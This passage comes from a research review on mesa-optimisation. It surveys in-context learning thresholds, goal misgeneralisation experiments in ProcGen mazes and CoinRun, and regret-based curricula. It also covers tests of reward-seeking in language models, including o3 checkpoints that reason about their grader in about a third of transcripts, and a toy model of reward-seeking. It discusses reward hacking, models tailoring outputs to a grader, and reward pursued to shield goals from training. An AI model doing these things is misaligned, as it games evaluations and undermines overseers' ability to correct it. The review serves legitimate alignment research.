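- For the training tasks, the best algorithm stores all $M$ coefficient lists and averages them, giving more weight to lists that fit the examples better.
- For new tasks, the best algorithm is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to the examples with a mild pull towards zero and makes no use of the stored lists.

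The researchers could therefore measure how close a transformer's predictions were to each algorithm's. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the stored-list algorithm and failed on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues located a threshold within this gradual change by training on more examples of the same tasks. The extra data moved the transformer towards the stored lists below the threshold, but towards ridge regression above it, even though the training set still contained only $M$ tasks. The threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) for a transformer with eight layers. For a smaller one with four layers, it lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and training for four times as long did not move it.

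The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks at 8 coefficients to $2^{16}$ at 32. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, while widening the larger one had no effect. The compression argument predicts the direction of both the weight decay effect and the small transformer effect.

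### Which kinds of variety count

Other properties of the data matter besides the number of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on handwritten characters from 1,623 classes. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by a query image for the transformer to label. A class kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise the labels. In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the query's class also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the transformer could instead copy the label from them.

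Separate tests distinguished the two strategies. In one, the transformer saw four examples each of two unfamiliar characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so only the context could help. In the other, the query was a familiar character that did not appear in the context, so only memory could help. Chan and colleagues found that the following changes favoured learning from context:

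- a larger share of bursty sequences
- more classes, from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 (the last number included rotated and mirrored characters)
- several possible labels per class, with one used consistently within each sequence
- more variation among the images in a class

Most of these changes also weakened memorisation. The exception was making some classes much more common than others. When the frequency of a class was proportional to 1 divided by its rank, as with words in many languages, the transformer memorised the ten most common classes and learned the rest from context. A controller could well plan on rare levels while recalling the answers to common ones, and a test curriculum that presents all levels equally often could miss this mixture.

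The study reports trends, with no single threshold. It also found that recurrent networks of the same size never learned from context, however the researchers tuned them. Yet Wang and colleagues' bandit player, which did learn within an episode, was a recurrent network. The difference is probably that memorising was useless on the bandits, which changed every episode, whereas the character labels were fixed and the networks could memorise them. The DRC networks that play Sokoban are recurrent too, so an experimenter should not assume that a threshold found in transformers applies to them.

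The distance between tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) restricted the training tasks to a cap on a sphere of possible tasks and tested transformers on tasks from the opposite side. The transformers succeeded only when the cap extended to about 120 degrees from its centre, and the number of dimensions made little difference. For a Sokoban curriculum, this suggests that a million similar levels may not replace some very different ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) found that variety also made training faster, because networks trained on tasks from several low-dimensional families learned the shared structure first and then picked up the differences quickly.

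### Two thresholds instead of one

Later work confirms the basic result. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the shift from memorising to generalising appears across several kinds of task. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model that can be analysed mathematically, error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. It also notes that the shift is not a phase transition in the strict physical sense, because the networks and datasets are finite.

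*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network could predict the next state by identifying which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and recalling that chain's table. It could also count which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, a method that also works on chains absent from training.

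Networks learned to recognise chains below the first threshold, at about 94 chains, and to count above it. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between the two mechanisms. Both start to develop inside the same network, and the one that predicts better early on receives more of the later training signal, which holds back the other. Slowing the learning of the counting mechanism about doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. Of 64 networks trained at 94 chains that differed only in their random seed, some learned to count early and the rest never did, so five seeds per condition could easily give the wrong impression this close to a threshold.

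The second threshold, about 7,000 chains, is an estimate of how many chains the network can store. Between the two thresholds, a network that has learned to count will eventually memorise the chains if training continues, but above the second threshold it should not.

Raventós and colleagues' threshold looks more like the second kind, since extra training did not bring memorisation back. A rough calculation supports this. By the usual count for this type of transformer, their larger network had about 1.6 million parameters and their smaller one 0.2 million, a factor of eight, and the thresholds differ by the same factor. But if storage were the only limit, widening the larger network should have raised its threshold, and it didn't, so the match may be a coincidence.

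Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a threshold from the data alone. Each of their documents has $T$ words, drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities over $K$ possible words. The general solution is the tallying rule from the bandit example: add one to the count of each word and divide by the total. The specialised solution stores the topics. The number of documents needed for each is roughly

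$$N_{\text{general}} = \frac{K^2}{2TG}, \qquad N_{\text{special}} = \frac{DK}{T}$$

where $G$ is the average improvement that tallying brings over a uniform guess. Only the second number depends on $D$. The general solution therefore comes first if $D$ is well above $K/(2G)$. With 32 possible words and 128 words per document, $G$ is about 0.23 and the threshold is about 70 topics. With 512 topics, the general solution should appear after roughly 17 documents and the specialised one after 128. One-layer transformers followed both formulas closely without any fitted parameters.

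Cagnetta and Christensen show that with enough data any sufficiently capable learner ends up specialised, whatever the number of topics. The earlier thresholds may therefore apply only to the training lengths at which they were measured, unless the network is too small to store the tasks.

| Study | What varied | Where the change came |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, larger network | Regression tasks | 16,384 to 32,768 |
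| Raventós and colleagues, smaller network | Regression tasks | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* | Spread of regression tasks | Cap of about 120 degrees |
| Gibson and colleagues, race | Markov chains | About 94 |
| Gibson and colleagues, storage | Markov chains | About 7,000 |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Topics | Well above $K/(2G)$ |

### Where the analogy with the diversity model fails

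These results resemble the diversity model's prediction that search is worthwhile only when enough instances need different behaviour. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where Hubinger and colleagues make this argument, predicts that search will help when most of the instances a system encounters are completely new. In the regression experiment, the change came at much lower diversity. At the basic training length, the larger network was trained on about 128 million sequences, so at the threshold each task had appeared between 4,000 and 8,000 times.

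The reason for the change also differs. In the diversity model, the controller searches because searching scores better. In the regression experiment, the stored-list algorithm has the lowest possible training loss at every $M$, yet a transformer above the threshold ends up with a higher loss. Gibson and colleagues moved their first threshold tenfold by changing the speed of learning. Both results depend on which algorithm training reaches first, which the diversity model leaves out by assuming that the base optimiser finds the best algorithm.

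Networks below the threshold already compute at run time. The stored-list algorithm compares $M$ candidate explanations with the evidence and favours the best, which sounds more like search than ridge regression does. Gibson and colleagues' memorising networks also adapted to their input. When the researchers took a network's internal summary of one chain and inserted it while the network was reading another, the network's predictions followed the first chain. Above the threshold, counting what came next is hardly a search. The experiments therefore locate the point at which networks begin to generalise to new tasks, but whether the networks search is a separate question on both sides of it.

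The method transfers to controllers better than the numbers do. An experimenter could train networks on a fixed list of $M$ bandits and compare them with two reference players, one that knows the list and one that only tallies each arm's wins and losses. Suppose the list has two bandits. In the first, arm A pays out with probability 0.9 and arm B with probability 0.1, and in the second these are reversed. After a single win on arm A, the player who knows the list expects A to pay out with probability 0.82, while the tallying player expects 0.67. If one pull remains, the network's estimate of future reward would show which player it resembles.

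### Whether learning within an episode is mesa-optimisation

Demski took the bandit results as some evidence that mesa-optimisation, broadly understood, would arise in practice. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimiser doesn't require explicit search. On this view, systems fall on a continuum from just performing a task to learning how to learn. A system further along is less constrained by its training data, so it has more room to pursue a wrong goal competently.

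The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the bandit experiment was close to no evidence that networks encode search. Shah argued that a player who doesn't know which arm is best has to look at the results of its pulls, just as a network playing the video game Pong has to look at where the ball is. Nobody describes the Pong network as having spontaneously developed a learning algorithm. But Shah also expected any intelligent policy trained by reinforcement learning to learn without weight updates, so the disagreement was partly over whether the result should make anyone more worried.

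Hubinger agreed with Shah about the bandits and added that the result follows from how reinforcement learning works. The base optimiser changes the weights only after the network has acted, so any adjustment during the episode has to come from the network itself. Hubinger's definition of an optimiser, restated on the podcast AXRP (2021), requires internal search, and a bandit player that keeps two tallies per arm does not need to search.

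Under Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control*, the bandit player is a controller because it can't take back a pull. A transformer that improves a regression fit over several layers is closer to a selection process, since only its final prediction counts. The regression results are therefore the better candidate for mesa-optimisation in the 2019 sense, at least where the evidence for gradient descent holds up.

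Two objections remain even there. The first is that the network has no explicit objective. It computes one formula, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error. In the example with 8, 4 and 2, no part of the sum could be swapped to make the network minimise absolute error instead. Being best by some measure is not enough to make the network an optimiser, because a bottle cap is also best by some measure. This objection seems right for the one-layer network. It also suggests training networks on tasks in which a cue indicates which error measure applies, then looking for an internal variable that switches the objective when edited. Finding one would be much stronger evidence of a mesa-objective. It is unclear how much editing such a test should allow, because an experimenter who edits enough of a network has built a new algorithm.

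The second objection is that fitting a regression is not agency, because reducing the squared error only makes an internal model match the input better and involves no preference about what happens in the world. That is true, but a system without such preferences can still be an optimiser, as gradient descent is. The lack of preferences affects how dangerous the optimiser is. The regression results still weaken the argument against mesa-optimisation that training could never produce an internal optimisation procedure because one would be too inefficient or too hard to reach. They do not address the argument that training will favour procedures that only improve predictions over procedures that pursue outcomes.

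## Testing which objective the controller pursues

The mazes with red doors illustrate the standard way to find out which goal a controller pursues. The experimenter trains the controller where two goals earn the same reward, then tests it where they lead to different behaviour. The result depends partly on how many training levels, if any, reward the two goals differently, so the experimenter can vary the selection pressure in this test by changing that number.

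### One maze and three outcomes

In 2019, Hubinger proposed training a controller on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. "Go to the exit" and "go to the arrow" then earn the same reward. The test maze is larger, and its arrow is somewhere other than the exit. There are three outcomes to score:

- **Intended goal:** the controller heads for the exit.
- **Proxy goal:** it heads for the arrow. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the controller still navigates well but goes to the wrong place.
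- **General failure:** it wanders or gets stuck, which tells us nothing about its goal.

Changing the maze's size and the arrow's position together risks making the controller fail altogether. Shah expected a recurrent network to fail completely if the maze grew. It is safer to test controllers in larger mazes with the arrow still at the exit, then move the arrow only for the controllers that solve those mazes.

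Hubinger also noted that such a test could be trivial. If an experimenter makes two goals identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the controller learns the unintended one. Testing which goals controllers tend to learn is more informative, and Hubinger guessed that they would favour goals that are simple to specify from the input and easy to pursue.

Soon afterwards, Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which the proxy is a means to the reward. An agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which can open one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that just collects keys will keep running into chests and score well. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. Agents can over-collect keys to different degrees, so Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones,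 one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible.

### The first results

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used ProcGen games to build versions of both proposals. They usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
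|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin at a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze, by position | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, by appearance | Goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

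The keys-and-chests agent sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Training on 100,000 levels made these agents skilful, but the coin was always at the end of the level, however the layout varied. The training therefore didn't determine whether they pursued the coin or the end. Experimenters who increase environment diversity to encourage search shouldn't expect it to correct the objective too, unless the added variety separates the goals.

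A further test on CoinRun shows why the experimenter shouldn't infer the objective from the critic's estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the agent's behaviour fitted "move right", and neither fitted "get the coin".

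### Separating a wrong goal from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal criterion for goal misgeneralisation. It compares the probability of a path $\tau$ through the test environment under two explanations. The first probability, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is averaged over agents that pursue various goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is averaged over simple devices that respond to what is in front of them by a fixed rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the test and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

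They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. For paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position, $-\log p$ was 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so the probability that an agent produced them was above 99.9%. For paths that wandered at random, it was 72 for agents and 69 for devices, and the probability was about 7%. The criterion worked, but computing the sums becomes impractical in larger environments.

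In this criterion, "agent" means only that a goal explains the path well, so a controller without internal search can satisfy it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the criterion also never defines low reward. A curriculum experiment needs that threshold before training, along with a baseline for how often the controller would reach a goal by accident. A controller heading for the end of a CoinRun level will sometimes hit the coin by chance, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had seen the coin only at the end of the level during training missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

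### Different seeds, different goals

The agent might have preferred the yellow gem because it often couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game's image compression made lines invisible to the agent about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the test with small mazes, pure colours and no dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

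The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could therefore follow a green line as well as a yellow gem. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

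Many agents were following a single colour channel, so asking whether they pursued colour or shape was partly the wrong question. An experimenter should list more than two candidate goals and include test levels where each pair would lead to different behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

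This test needs more seeds than a test of whether controllers plan at all. If a fifth of training runs produce an unusual goal, a test with five seeds has a 33% chance of missing it, and a test with 20 seeds has a 1% chance. Some goals are even rarer. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Mapping preferences over many objects

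Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, later used 276 tests instead of one. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded whether the agent reached the first object, the second or neither.

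To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest. Nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects.

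In Brown and Young's experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The two experiments differed in their objects, images and training, so neither result establishes a general rule about whether networks rely more on shape or colour. Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals in turn, and goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. They used one seed per training sequence, which their many related sequences partly make up for. But given the variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, a surprising result for a single agent needs more runs to confirm it.

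Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history. In their model, each feature has a learned weight and a salience, which is how easily the network learns to value the feature. Training on an object raises the weights of its features until the object reaches a fixed value. As an invented example, suppose shape has salience 2, colour has salience 1, all weights start at zero and the features don't interact. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has $2^2/(2^2+1^2) = 4/5$ of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5. If the red cross is worth 5, the blue cross is worth 4 and the red ring 1, and the agent should choose the blue cross over the red ring about 95% of the time.

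The full model, which lets training on one feature affect the value of another, predicted the preferences of new agents better than the alternatives tested. An experimenter could use such a model to write down expected preferences before training. However, consistent preferences are not evidence of search, because a controller that turned towards whichever object most strongly activated its feature detectors would also show them.

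### Varying the share of levels that separate the goals

The most direct way to apply selection pressure to the objective is to include some training levels in which the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun levels, agents pursued the coin much more reliably in the test. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner of the maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

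*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why it may not be enough for a small share of training levels to separate the goals. Suppose that share is $\alpha$, and that a controller pursuing the proxy loses $C$ on each of those levels and nothing on the others. Its average loss is $\alpha C$. If the best possible return is 1, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $C = 0.8$, the controller loses 0.0008 on average. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best average return could stop while the controller still pursues the proxy.

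They propose choosing levels by regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

$V$ is the expected return under the intended goal. Minimax-regret training minimises the policy's largest regret over all mixes of levels. The proxy-pursuing controller has a regret of 0.8 on the separating levels however rare they are, so training that selects for high regret will keep presenting them. Since the controller can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.001 of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.001 on any mix of levels.

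This guarantee assumes that the process can find the worst levels. To test practical versions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games and varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared random sampling with two methods that keep a store of high-regret levels. One can only replay levels it has already sampled, while the other can also edit them. They estimated regret using either the exact best possible return or the best return achieved so far on the level.

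| Game | Share needed with random sampling | Result with regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but editing with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

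The best combination, editing with exact regret, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels, even one in 100,000. But computing exact regret requires a program that can solve each level, which an experimenter will have for a small maze but not for most tasks.

In the keys and chests environment, selecting levels by estimated regret failed to pick out the ones that would have corrected the agent. If the agent has never done well on a level, the best return so far is low, so the level appears to have little regret. This problem affects levels with few chests because a key-collecting agent is unlikely to do well on them by chance.

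Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels and that theirs finds more. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses learnability, a measure based on how often the agent succeeds, because regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. A common version scores a level as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This could be a poor choice for correcting goals, because a controller that always pursues the proxy has $p = 0$ on a separating level, so the level scores zero, the same as one it has mastered.

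### Adding the share to a curriculum experiment

The 2% share that helped in CoinRun would not have been enough in two of the three grid games, so an experimenter can't assume that a threshold from one task applies to another. A sensible pilot would test shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

The number of separating levels matters as well as their share. One percent of a fixed set of 900,000 Sokoban levels is 9,000 levels, but 1% of a set of 1,000 is only ten, and a network could memorise the right answers to all ten while pursuing the proxy everywhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new levels throughout training. With a fixed set, the test must use separating levels that the controller has never seen, and the results should list both the share and the number.

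Regret-based selection makes the share of separating levels harder to control. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the choice of levels affects how the learner develops, and the learner's behaviour then affects which levels come next. Two runs that both start at $\alpha = 1\%$ may therefore end up training on very different mixes, so the experimenter should log the share in the training updates themselves.

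High-regret levels may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the two goals, which could make internal search more worthwhile. Training a second controller on randomly sampled levels, with the share of separating levels matched to the log, would help test this. If both controllers pursue the same goal but only the first one plans, the extra difficulty is a more likely cause of the planning than the separation of the goals.

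Passing the test rules out only the proxies that the test levels separate from the intended goal. The method also requires a correct reward on those levels. In a maze, the experimenter can easily reward reaching the cheese and not the corner, but in a task with unclear goals, the reward may be least reliable in the rare cases.

### Showing the controller its reward

Moving objects around can't show whether a controller has its goal built into its weights or reads the goal from its surroundings. Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes a test for this. The experimenter trains a controller that receives its reward from the previous step as part of its observation, then alters the displayed value at test time. The network needs some memory to track rewards over several steps.

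If the controller continues to earn the original reward, its goal is probably in the weights. If it switches to raising the displayed number, it is following the display. Hubinger counts a controller that does badly on both measures as a possible case of a goal in the weights. But an unfamiliar display might just disrupt the network, so that outcome is better recorded as general failure.

The proposal includes one comparison group of controllers that are never shown their reward and another whose controllers are shown, before each move, the reward each available action would bring. Controllers in the second group can do well in training by picking the action with the highest displayed reward. Following the displayed rewards should be most common in that group.

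The curriculum determines whether the display matters. In a maze where cheese always earns the reward, the controller can see the cheese and has little use for the displayed number. But if red objects earn the reward in some episodes and blue objects in others, and only the display reveals which, the controller must read the display to do well. An experimenter could vary the share of such episodes to see how much selection pressure it takes before controllers follow the display when it conflicts with a familiar goal.

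The bandit player in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) is an extreme case, because its past rewards were its only evidence about which arm was better. Suppose arm A wins 90% of the time and arm B wins 10%, but the display shows wins as losses and losses as wins. A player that relies on the display will settle on arm B and win 10% of the time.

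This result alone would not show that the player wants a high number on the display. In training, the display accurately reflected the payouts, so a player trying to win often would have acted the same way as one trying to make the display high. To separate these goals, the experimenter has to give the player another reliable sign of a win, such as a coin that drops into view, and train it on some episodes where only the coin is visible and others where only the display is. The experimenter then tests the player on an episode in which the coin and the display disagree.

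No one appears to have published Hubinger's test on trained controllers. The closest experiment concerns language models, where reward-seeking raises a similar question. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models their earlier attempts at a task and the reward for each. They then reversed the rewards, replaced them with random values or removed them. Seeing earlier attempts improved the models' performance, but altering or removing the rewards hardly changed the improvement.

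A second experiment compared six models on coding tasks, keeping the earlier attempts the same but giving them true, random or reversed rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and task, 213 showed no improvement over a model without the earlier attempts. In the other 147, true rewards beat both random and reversed ones only 14 times. If the kind of reward made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would come first in about 49. Ties did not count as wins for true rewards and could explain the lower figure, but the result is no evidence that the models were using the rewards.

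Training never required these models to read the reward text, so the result doesn't predict what a controller would do after training that did. It does show that a model can improve while its reward is displayed for reasons other than the reward. Hubinger's test should therefore include the random and blank displays too.

### Combining the goal test with probes

Goal misgeneralisation does not show that a controller searches. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Like the lunar lander, the CoinRun agent may need only a few rules, such as moving right and avoiding obstacles. One of the researchers later wrote that whether an agent counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. An agent that reliably solves mazes could reasonably count as one without explicit search, he wrote, although the 2019 definition excludes it.

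Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Depending on the maze, the agent pursued either the cheese or the top-right corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that compared routes should choose by the number of steps, so the agent's behaviour looks more like attraction to nearby cheese.

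The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one part of the network, that seemed to track the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

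This is good causal evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to steer. But a controller that only turned towards the cheese, without searching, would also use its location. To find out whether a controller searches for a particular goal, the experimenter has to examine its plans in levels where the possible goals require different routes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a grid world with the best possible ones and decodes its plans with probes. It concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to assess goal-directedness.

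A probe trained to find "the goal" in levels where the cheese is always in the corner might find either the cheese or the corner. The path probes from the Sokoban studies avoid this ambiguity because their labels are the moves the controller goes on to make. Their accuracy still needs checking on levels that separate the possible objectives, where the network's activations may differ from those in training.

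For Sokoban, an experimenter could paint a coloured mark on every target square in training, then put the marks and targets on different squares for the test while rewarding only boxes on targets. The combined test would go as follows:

1. Check that the controller solves new levels in which marks and targets coincide.
2. Record whether it pushes boxes to marks, to targets or to neither when they are apart.
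3. Decode its plan before the first push and see where the planned paths end.
4. Edit the plan so that it leads a box to the other kind of square, and see whether the controller follows.
5. Look for competing paths to both kinds of square. If there are any, edit the features that represent the mark and see whether a different path wins.

If a controller pushes boxes to the marks but has no detectable plan, it has the wrong behavioural objective, but it may or may not have a mesa-objective. If its planned paths also lead to the marks, and editing them changes the pushes, then the controller has a plan for the proxy goal that influences its behaviour. Only the fifth step tests whether the controller searches among plans and how it chooses between them.

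It is easier to test which objective a DRC pursues than it would be with most networks. FAR.AI found that some of the DRC's planned paths grow backwards from the target squares. If training on marked targets had taught a DRC to pursue the marks, those paths should start from the marks when the marks and targets are on different squares, and an experimenter could see this before the controller moved.

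## Varying reinforcement learning to test language models for reward-seeking

Language models lack the board-shaped memory that makes a DRC's plans easy to find, but many write out their reasoning before they act. Some of that reasoning is about the grader, meaning the program or model that scores their outputs in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it thinks will score well. The researchers ran two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 on tests meant to bring out this behaviour. The models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

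### How reward-seeking relates to search

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other, which shows that counting instances of reward hacking doesn't measure reward-seeking. A boat in a racing game that collects points by spinning in circles is reward hacking, but it can't be seeking reward because it has no concept of a reward model. A language model that could hard-code the answers to some tests, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking.

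Reward-seeking suits a test of varied training because it can work wherever there is a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis about what training produces, since reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. It can also involve real search, in which a model lists several answers, predicts how the grader would score each and submits the one with the highest predicted score.

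That case comes close to the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser, but reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it covers more. A model that had only learned to copy whatever style it predicts the grader will prefer would count as a reward-seeker, even though it does not compare options. The search may also take place partly in the written text, whereas Hubinger and colleagues meant a search inside the network. The definition also does not specify the model's final goal. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or to prevent training from changing some other goal, in which case reward is only a means to its mesa-objective.

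A commenter on *Physics of RL*, the post that supplies the toy model below, drew a related distinction between planning ahead and treating the reward process as something to influence. A policy could tamper with its reward by accident, get reinforced for it, and end up tampering reliably without planning to.

### A toy model with two ways to earn reward

*Physics of RL*, published in early 2026, asks when reinforcement learning should produce reward-seeking at all. A model can earn full reward with no concept of reward, at the extreme by memorising a good action for every training environment. The post sorts each attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about reward. Its expected reward in an environment is then

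$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $a$ is the average reward of such attempts (the "reward-seeking skill") and $b$ is the average reward of the others (the "local skill"). Local skill consists of heuristics that work in one environment and may be useless in the next. The difference $a - b$ is the skill gap.

Training changes all three quantities. The post represents each one by a hidden variable passed through the logistic function $\sigma$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Each variable has a learnability, which sets how fast it can move, and each skill improves in proportion to how much the model uses it. The simplest equations that fit this description let every hidden variable climb the gradient of $R$. With $p = \sigma(z)$, $a = \sigma(x)$ and $b = \sigma(y)$, they are

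$$\dot z = \alpha_p\, p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad \dot x = \alpha_a\, p\, a(1-a), \qquad \dot y = \alpha_b\,(1-p)\, b(1-b)$$

where the dots mean rates of change and the $\alpha$s are the learnabilities.

If the model starts out reasoning about reward in 1% of attempts, those attempts earn 0.8 on average and the others 0.2, and every learnability is 1, then reward-seeking loses despite its large initial advantage. At the start, $\dot z$ is about 0.006 and $\dot y$ about 0.158, so the local skill's variable moves 27 times as fast. The local skill reaches 0.8 after about 13 units of time, when $p$ has risen only from 1% to 1.04%. After that, the skill gap is negative and reward-seeking declines. For reward-seeking to win, $\alpha_p$ would have to be about 25 times $\alpha_b$.

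Reward-seeking can also win when it starts out only as effective as the local strategy, if the model gets better at it quickly enough. But if the model tries reward-seeking in only 1% of attempts, it gets only 1% of its practice at it. To keep pace, it would have to improve 99 times as much per attempt at reward-seeking as at the local strategy.

### Adding environments

More environments help reward-seeking if progress in one carries over to the rest. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, trained in parallel, and a fraction $c$ of any improvement in one transfers to each of the others. If transfers simply add up, as the post assumes, each learnability becomes

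$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,[1 + (N-1)\,c]$$

with a separate $c$ for the habit of reasoning about reward and for each skill. Take the losing example above, let the habit transfer with $c = 0.5$, and let neither skill transfer at all. The effective $\alpha_p$ then reaches the required 25 or so at about 50 environments, which the post would call the critical diversity. If the model starts by reasoning about reward in 0.1% of attempts, the critical diversity is about 510. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate needs roughly ten times as many environments, which gives a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The post reports the same kind of line from its own calculations.

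Diversity favours reward-seeking here because the model can reuse the habit in other environments but can't reuse the local heuristics. If local skill also transferred with $c = 0.5$, both learnabilities would grow by the same factor, and extra environments would only produce the same outcome sooner. The general method wins in the 2019 diversity model because it scores better, whereas in this model both methods can eventually earn full reward and the one that improves first wins.

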